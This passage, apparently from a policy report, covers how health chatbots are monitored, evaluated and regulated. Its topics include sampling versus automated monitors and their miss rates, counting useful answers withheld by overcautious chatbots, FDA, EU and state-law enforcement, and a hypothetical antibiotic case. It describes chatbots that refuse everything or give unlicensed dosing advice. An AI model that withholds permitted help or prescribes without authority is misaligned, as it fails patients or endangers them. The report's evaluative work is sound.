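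About 100 people used Therabot, sending an average of 260 messages each. If Therabot sent one reply per message, the 13 corrections amount to about 1 in 2,000 replies, but they could have affected up to one user in eight. The share of users better measures how many patients breaches affect.

Such supervision is hard to extend to a large service. One of the researchers personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that there are 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. If a provider had to read every message, the chatbot would do little to relieve that shortage.

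Reviewing a random sample of conversations takes far less work than reviewing them all. A 5% sample gives an unbiased estimate of the breach rate, but it misses 95% of breaches on average. If a month's conversations contained 10 breaches, the chance of finding at least one would be about 40%.

Software can review every conversation, but it can miss a chatbot's bad responses even when it reliably detects patients in danger. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on 100 therapy transcripts that clinicians had invented. The monitor recognised every user who showed signs of self-harm, but only 74% of the transcripts in which the AI therapist responded badly to such signs. None of the monitor's eight categories covered unauthorised medical advice.

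| Method | Delay | Staff time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor rates every reply (Mo) | Up to 15 minutes | About four ratings per conversation, a full review and a message to the patient | The patient has often read the reply already |
| Staff read every message (Therabot) | Minutes in urgent cases | About 26,000 patients' messages in the trial, plus the replies | It needs too many staff |
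| Staff review a random 5% | Up to a month, if monthly | One conversation in 20 | It misses most individual breaches |
| Software reviews everything | Potentially seconds | Little, apart from checking the flags | It missed a problem in 16 of 100 test transcripts |

None of these trials gives a cost in money. A common compromise is to have software raise alerts and staff read only those. In the pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of users triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none led them to contact the user. That workload is manageable for a pilot, but staff would still need to review the random sample that Scult and colleagues recommend alongside alerts.

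OpenAI automatically monitors health conversations in ChatGPT. In June it reported that the share of replies flagged for possible factual problems had fallen by 71% in two months, but it did not give the starting rate. If the rate had fallen from 1% to 0.29%, for example, 2.9 million of every billion replies would still be flagged.

### Counting the useful answers withheld

A chatbot that answers every question with "please ask your doctor" is useless, but it never diagnoses or prescribes, so it gets a perfect score on a test that counts only breaches. If developers are judged on breaches alone, each change that makes the chatbot vaguer will look like an improvement.

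The remedy is to add a second set of questions that the chatbot ought to answer. Clinicians agree in advance what a useful reply to each must contain, such as the leaflet's instruction for one missed pill or an explanation of what ferritin is. A grader then counts the replies that omit it, even if they sound helpful. Pairing each forbidden question with a similar permitted one shows whether the chatbot can tell them apart.

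Here are invented results for three chatbots, each tested on 200 patients who press for forbidden advice and 200 permitted questions:

| Chatbot | Breaches | Useful answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 200 |
| Strict | 2 | 60 |
| Less strict | 6 | 12 |

Suppose that users press the chatbot in 500 of every 10,000 real conversations and ask ordinary questions in the rest. The strict chatbot would commit 5 breaches and withhold 2,850 useful answers, while the less strict one would commit 15 and withhold 570. The stricter design withholds 228 more useful answers for each breach it prevents. As with the message check's false alarms, whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the breaches are. With only 200 cases, the difference between 2 and 6 breaches could be chance, but the difference between 60 and 12 withheld answers could not.

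The source of the permitted questions matters too. The 500 borderline prompts that Lyu and colleagues used began as harmful requests, which were rewritten and kept only if at least four of seven safety models judged them harmless. They help test how a system behaves near the boundary, but a clinic also needs to test the routine questions that most of its patients ask.

### Incident reports and model updates

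Patients and clinicians will notice some failures that monitoring misses, so they need an easy way to report them. A report should include the full conversation, the model version, the system prompt and what the patient did next. Doctors had no such record for the man with bromide poisoning, so they could not establish what ChatGPT had told him.

Reports should include near misses. The study by Brodeur and colleagues had no safety stops, but supervisors made three remarks to patients. Those remarks are more useful to a developer than the lack of stops because they show what to fix. A lack of reports is also weak evidence of safety, since a patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassured may never connect the later illness with the conversation.

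An update to the underlying model can invalidate earlier results. The Boston team switched models after 50 encounters, so the study had no stops in about 50 conversations with each model. That is compatible with a stop rate of up to 6% for either model.

The models used as judges also change. In the study by Reis and colleagues, GPT-4o-latest agreed with the doctors less than GPT-4o did on all four chatbots' replies, so switching between them would change the scores even if the chatbot stayed the same. A new prompt can also change the results. The revision that made Lyu and colleagues' system block more replies changed the outcome for 126 of 500 conversations, although the replies were identical.

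A developer can guard against this by staying on one model version where the supplier allows it, keeping a permanent set of test conversations, and rerunning them after every change. The developer should change the chatbot and the judge separately, and have clinicians regrade a sample each time. Even so, a fixed test will catch only large changes. A developer would need about 235,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had doubled a breach rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

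For that reason, an updated model should reach patients gradually. Alan first released Mo to its own employees, then to a small share of members under the supervision of specially trained doctors, and then to half of its members. It moved to the next stage only when Mo met set targets for safety and stability. Repeating these stages for a major update would limit how many patients encounter a new fault before someone notices it.

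## Enforcement by law, licensing boards and model providers' terms

Testing can show that a chatbot diagnoses patients, but it can't make the developer fix the problem. Pressure to do so can come from licensing boards, which act against people who practise medicine without a licence, and from device regulators, which can demand evidence before a product goes on sale. Some states have passed laws about AI therapy, and companies that supply language models can cut off customers who break their terms. These powers work best against products that claim to be medical, so a general assistant that makes no such claim can give much the same advice with less risk of enforcement.

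### Licensing law and who answers for software

Each American state decides who may practise medicine, usually by restricting certain acts as well as titles. New York's Education Law defines the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease, pain, injury, deformity or physical condition. California makes it a crime to do such things without a licence, or to help someone else do so. On a plain reading, a chatbot that tells a woman she has a bladder infection and should take nitrofurantoin has done at least one of the acts New York lists.

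Software can't hold a medical licence, because states grant them to people who have finished medical school, trained under supervision and passed exams. A board couldn't usefully punish software either, since it has no livelihood to lose. A person or company therefore has to answer for it:

- A clinician who uses the software to treat patients normally answers to the board for their care, much as they would for a junior colleague's work.
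- A clinic that puts a chatbot on its website may face a malpractice claim from a patient who follows its advice.
- The developer may be the only candidate when someone uses a consumer assistant alone. Pennsylvania's suit against the company behind Character.AI tests this theory.

Read literally, the broad statutory lists might cover a relative who recommends aspirin. A medical textbook explains which antibiotic treats a bladder infection, but people don't generally regard its publisher as practising medicine. In Justice Byron White's view, set out in *Lowe v. SEC*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about investment newsletters, someone practises a profession when they personally take charge of a client's affairs and exercise judgement in light of that client's needs. This is close to the distinction in g-AMIE's design between general information and individualised advice. A chatbot that asks about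 a woman's symptoms, allergies and kidneys before it names a drug falls on the professional side.

A developer might reply that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words as speech. In another lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to treat its chatbot's output as protected speech, but the ruling was preliminary and the question remains open for other courts.

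Licensing boards are also not well equipped for this work because they mostly handle complaints about individual professionals. Athni warns that existing licensing and consumer protection laws may not be enough. Another agency can overrule a board, as Utah's AI office did when it kept the prescription pilot running against the medical board's advice. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) suggests similar disputes could follow in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which have their own sandboxes.

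### When a chatbot is a medical device

American law defines a medical device partly as a product intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, and software can qualify. Riskier devices generally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale.

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, sets out the four conditions in the statute. The software must meet all of them:

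1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from lab tests, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

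A chatbot that advises patients can't meet the last two conditions, because a patient isn't a health care professional. Under the guidance, the FDA's other digital health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. Software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms and lab values can therefore be exempt when it shows the list to a doctor, but not when it shows the same list to the patient. CITI Program, a training provider, describes decision support for patients as "generally device territory".

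A chatbot that loses the exemption is a device only if it has a medical purpose, and even then the FDA can decide not to enforce its rules for devices it considers low-risk. Its 2022 policy on medical apps did this for software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. That policy covers many simple symptom checkers, but it is much less clear that it covers a chatbot that generates its own questions and reads the user's medical records.

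Under its January guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble. The guidance is stricter about urgent decisions. If the software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA still oversees it, presumably because the doctor has less time to check the prediction.

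### The FDA's position on chatbots since January

The FDA has not yet written specific rules for health chatbots. In August it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes it in detail. The paper rates risk by how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting with full autonomy (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*), and by how much harm an incorrect output could do. Utah's pilots show why both scales are useful, since software for acne creams and software for blood thinners could act with equal independence but carry very different risks.

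The paper raises several problems relevant to the five prohibitions. Patients may be less able than clinicians to judge whether an answer is reliable. A conversation can start with general information and become more directive as it continues, so a chatbot might start to function as a regulated medical device partway through. Software that decides when to involve a clinician can do harm by escalating too rarely or too often.

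The FDA is considering a "competency-based" evaluation, modelled loosely on how clinicians earn their credentials. A developer would test the software's medical knowledge, communication and safety behaviour, then confirm the results with clinical evidence. This might come from a prospective study or from "shadow deployment", in which the software runs alongside real care without affecting it. According to RAPS, the agency would evaluate the product as patients encounter it, not the underlying model alone. This makes sense because the same model can behave very differently with another system prompt or without a message check.

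The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Some uncertainty is unavoidable, since no affordable trial can detect a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations. But the first patients to use the product would bear more of the risk.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* requests early input and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States traditionally license doctors, so testing whether software is competent to practise would be an unfamiliar role for the FDA.

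Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors, in their comments to the agency, want technology companies held responsible for safety and performance because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two scales but opposes extending the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition, which is the main point in dispute for general assistants.

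Meanwhile, the agency has been fairly permissive. MedTech Dive reports that the agency plans to develop further guidance and that its TEMPO pilot exempts some generative AI tools from authorisation before sale. Law360 reports that a meeting on chatbots and mental health showed that federal regulators see chatbots as a possible way to expand access to care.

### What "not intended for diagnosis" achieves

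Companies write "not intended for diagnosis" because whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use. The phrase helps them but doesn't by itself determine intended use, which FDA regulations define by the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. Advertisements, statements by company representatives and the product's design can be evidence of that intent. For the same reason, Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises makers of wellness products to check their marketing as well as their labels.

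If a company's terms say "not intended for diagnosis" but its advertisement shows a woman typing her symptoms and learning that she has a bladder infection, the FDA could reasonably rely on the advertisement. The agency has a much weaker case if the company advertises only a general assistant and users ask it medical questions unprompted, because the company's knowledge that customers use its product medically isn't enough on its own to establish a medical purpose.

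ChatGPT did not become a medical device when OpenAI dropped its "not intended for diagnosis" disclaimer in July, and the FDA could still examine what the health feature does if OpenAI restored the disclaimer.

Under this approach, a company that openly sells diagnostic software must pay to prove that it works, while a competitor can offer the same model with a disclaimer and may avoid that cost. Patients may then find it easier to get a diagnosis from the untested product.

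### Device rules in the EU and the United Kingdom

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation covers a product also depends on the purpose the manufacturer gives it, including in promotional material. The regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that advises professionals. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess software in all three classes before it is sold.

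An AI medical device that needs such an assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Its maker must then manage risks, keep records and design the product so that people can oversee it. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For the uses that the Act lists separately, which include triage of emergency patients, the duties start in December 2027. The medical device rules still apply in the meantime.

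Britain similarly treats AI used for medical purposes as a medical device, according to the UK government's *Non-technical summary* (2025). Manufacturers can certify low-risk devices themselves, while independent bodies check the rest. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had to monitor their devices after sale and investigate serious problems.

The UK regulator's guidance on medical software is more explicit about disclaimers than the American rules. The regulator does not accept a general statement that a product isn't a medical device if the maker's other material makes or implies medical claims. But some health AI, most obviously general assistants, falls outside the definition of a medical device. In a summary published for a review of the rules, the government acknowledges that a future framework should consider these tools too, and estimates that nearly one person in ten already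 uses AI chatbots for health advice.

### State laws on AI therapy

American states have moved faster on mental health than on the rest of medicine. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, compares the statutes, including these four:

| State | In force | Main prohibition | Maximum penalty per violation | Does the law let a patient sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | Offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | $10,000 | No |
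| Nevada | July 2025 | Presenting AI as a therapist or doctor, or programming it specifically to provide mental health care | $15,000 | No |
| Utah | May 2025 | Selling users' health information, or targeting advertisements from what they type | $2,500 | No |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 | Yes, through consumer protection law |

Rhode Island copied the structure of Illinois's law almost word for word in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month. Ruder lists seven states with bans, including Colorado and Maine, which Moen leaves out, possibly because Moen included only laws available from an official source. Unlike Moen, Ruder does not count Utah, which allows therapy chatbots and regulates them.

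The wording determines which products these laws cover. Illinois exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to offer therapy, and Nevada's restriction on what AI may do applies to systems "specifically programmed" for mental health care. Both laws clearly prohibit selling an app as an AI therapist, but they probably don't apply to ChatGPT when someone tells it about a divorce, though many people use it for emotional support.

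Illinois also bars licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". Read literally, the last restriction could forbid safety features like that of Grow Therapy's coach, which screens clients' messages for psychosis. A state that wants safer chatbots might reasonably exempt such screening.

Little is publicly known about how often states have imposed these penalties, but the laws have had some effect without fines. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the therapy app Ash had blocked new users in Illinois. Leaving the state is the safest choice for a specialist company, but its former users may switch to a general assistant that the ban doesn't cover.

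California did not join these states, as Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903 (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026). The bill would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice (So, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*, 2026). Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, wanted to allow AI to support clinicians and do administrative work but not to practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice*, 2026).

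Governor Newsom signed California's SB 1119, which covers companion chatbots that interact with children. The law requires independent safety audits and allows a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, to sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The right to sue is a stronger remedy than the Illinois and Nevada bans give patients, because those bans rely on a state agency to act.

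A larger group of laws covers companion chatbots in general. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that these laws commonly require crisis procedures and forbid misrepresentations about licensed professional services. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. A companion chatbot that claims to be a psychiatrist may break a chatbot law as well as an older medical practice act.

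### What the model providers' terms forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict medical uses of their models by contract. Each revises its terms fairly often, so the dates matter:

| Provider | Terms | Restriction on medical use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policies, October 2025 | No tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional |
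| Anthropic | Usage policy, September 2025 | Businesses that give consumers medical guidance must have a qualified professional review it first, and must disclose the use of AI |
| Google | Generative AI policy, December 2024 | No misleading claims of expertise in health, if made to deceive |

Google's separate terms for developers building on Gemini have gone further by restricting clinical use and medical advice. Anthropic's policy exempts wellness advice, such as tips on sleep or exercise.

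Some news reports, including one by Law360, describe OpenAI's rule as a ban on using its products for medical advice, leaving out the exception for professional involvement. Such reports led some people to think in late 2025 that ChatGPT had stopped discussing health. OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour hadn't changed, and it launched a dedicated health feature about two months later.

Model providers' terms mainly govern what customers do with the models. If a start-up builds a prescribing app on OpenAI's model with no clinician involved, OpenAI can close its account, which could shut the app down within hours, faster than any licensing board can act. But when ChatGPT itself recommends a drug to a consumer, OpenAI would have to enforce the policy by closing the account of the consumer, who is the person that needs protection from bad advice.

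A model provider can protect patients better through training and message checks, which it applies to its own products, than by enforcing its terms. It may have little incentive to look for violations by paying customers, and the three companies don't appear to publish how many accounts they close for unlicensed medical advice. Patients usually can't enforce the terms themselves, because the contract is between the provider and the company that built the app.

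### One case: a chatbot recommends an antibiotic

Suppose the woman with burning urination and an aching back asks a general-purpose chatbot what to take and mentions that she has nitrofurantoin left over from last year. The chatbot tells her to take 100 mg twice a day for five days. She has a kidney infection, which nitrofurantoin treats poorly, and three days later she is in hospital. The chatbot had disclosed that it was AI and had never claimed to hold a licence.

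| Legal lever | Who could act | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing law | Medical board or state attorney general | Possibly, if a court treats the advice as unlicensed practice by the company |
| Device law | FDA | Only if the assistant has a medical purpose |
| AI therapy laws | State agency | No, because a kidney infection isn't a mental health condition |
| Disclosure and title laws | State agency or licensing board | Probably not, because the chatbot was honest about what it was |
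| Provider's terms | The provider | Technically perhaps, but only against the woman |
| Consumer protection law | State attorney general | If the company made misleading claims about safety or accuracy |
| Negligence or product liability | The woman | Yes, if she can show that a fault in the product caused her injury |

The medical board has the most direct claim, because recommending a drug and dose for a named patient is central to what doctors do. But this case is harder to prove than Pennsylvania's, where the state could point to a false title and an invented licence number. The board would have to argue that advice alone is medical practice. A ruling in its favour might cover millions of ordinary conversations, which could make a court cautious.

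The federal rule on prescriptions doesn't help much, because it requires a licensed practitioner's order before a pharmacy dispenses the drug, and she already had the pills. The Associated Press notes that state and federal law don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but a pharmacist who might stop a patient from taking leftover tablets never sees the recommendation.

An attorney general might have an easier case against a company that advertised its assistant as safe for choosing medicines. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI to hospitals, over what the state considered misleading claims about how rarely its software made things up. Pieces denied wrongdoing. Consumer protection law is therefore one of the few ways to act against hidden uncertainty, at least when an advertisement overstates how reliable the software is.

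Only a private lawsuit would compensate the woman. She would probably sue for negligence or a defective product, because a malpractice claim usually requires a relationship between a professional and a patient. She would need the transcript, which should show whether she mentioned her back and whether the chatbot asked about fever. The company might argue that she would have taken the pills anyway, or that it had told her in its terms not to rely on the answer. Few courts have ruled on arguments like these.

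Small changes to the facts would bring in different authorities:

- If a character called "Dr. Sarah" had claimed a licence, the medical board would have a case much like Pennsylvania's.
- If a clinic had put the chatbot on its website, the clinic would have to answer for it, and the model's provider could suspend the clinic's account.
- If an app sold as an AI psychiatrist had recommended an antidepressant in Illinois, the state could seek a fine under its therapy law.
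- If the software had sent a new prescription to a pharmacy, it would have broken prescribing law unless a state had waived its own rules and the FDA had chosen not to intervene.

In the original case, most likely no authority will act, because the woman may not think to complain and no agency routinely inspects consumer conversations.

### Existing law, new licences or federal control

Some people want licensing boards and attorneys general to apply existing laws. This is quick, and it treats a company that practises medicine without a licence like anyone else who does so. It works well against false titles but badly against competent advice from an honest chatbot, because a medical practice act can forbid the advice but provides no way to approve it. If software becomes safe enough to treat bladder infections, regulators who take this approach can only ignore the law or enforce it against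 a useful product.

Some proposals would create something like a licence for AI. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if a state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the software. Utah's pilots are a limited version of this idea. Such a licence could specify what the software may do, require monitoring and end if results got worse.

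Unlike a doctor, a chatbot that passes an exam can change overnight, because an update can alter every copy of its model. A licence would therefore have to cover a particular version and specify which changes require another test. It would also need backing from an insurer or company with enough money to pay injured patients, because suspending the software doesn't compensate them.

A third camp wants federal policy to override state AI laws. Companies can point to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), which reports that states introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills that year. One chatbot serves users in every state, and complying with dozens of different definitions of therapy costs money without obviously protecting anyone. WilmerHale reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in September and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation.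 Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes critics who warn that the federal stance could weaken accountability and consumer protection.

Trump's executive order of December 2025 created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists possible grounds for these challenges, including conflict with federal law and the Commerce Clause, which limits state interference with trade between states. The order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but it can't repeal a state law by itself. Jenner & Block noted in the spring that attempts in Congress to override state laws had so far failed.

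The first target was a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, the only state law that the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April, and two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) reports that enforcement then paused and that legislators introduced a weaker replacement. In August the department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)).

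Neither case concerned health care, and the equal protection argument against Colorado would be hard to apply to a ban on AI therapy. A Commerce Clause challenge would also have to overcome states' long history of requiring out-of-state doctors to get a local licence before treating their residents. The federal government also supports some enforcement. In November the Justice Department created a separate task force to coordinate its own criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

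Congress has not passed a federal law on AI therapy, so overriding state laws now would remove rules for many chatbots without creating a national standard. Such a standard would suit a product that works the same way everywhere, but the case for federal control would be much stronger if Congress first decided what evidence to require before a chatbot advises patients.

Federal approval could also limit patients' right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval of a device blocks many injury claims under state law. This protection mostly doesn't cover devices that the FDA clears through its quicker route, which compares a new device with an existing one. If the FDA began to authorise chatbots that recommend drugs, its choice of route could decide whether a patient harmed by one could sue.
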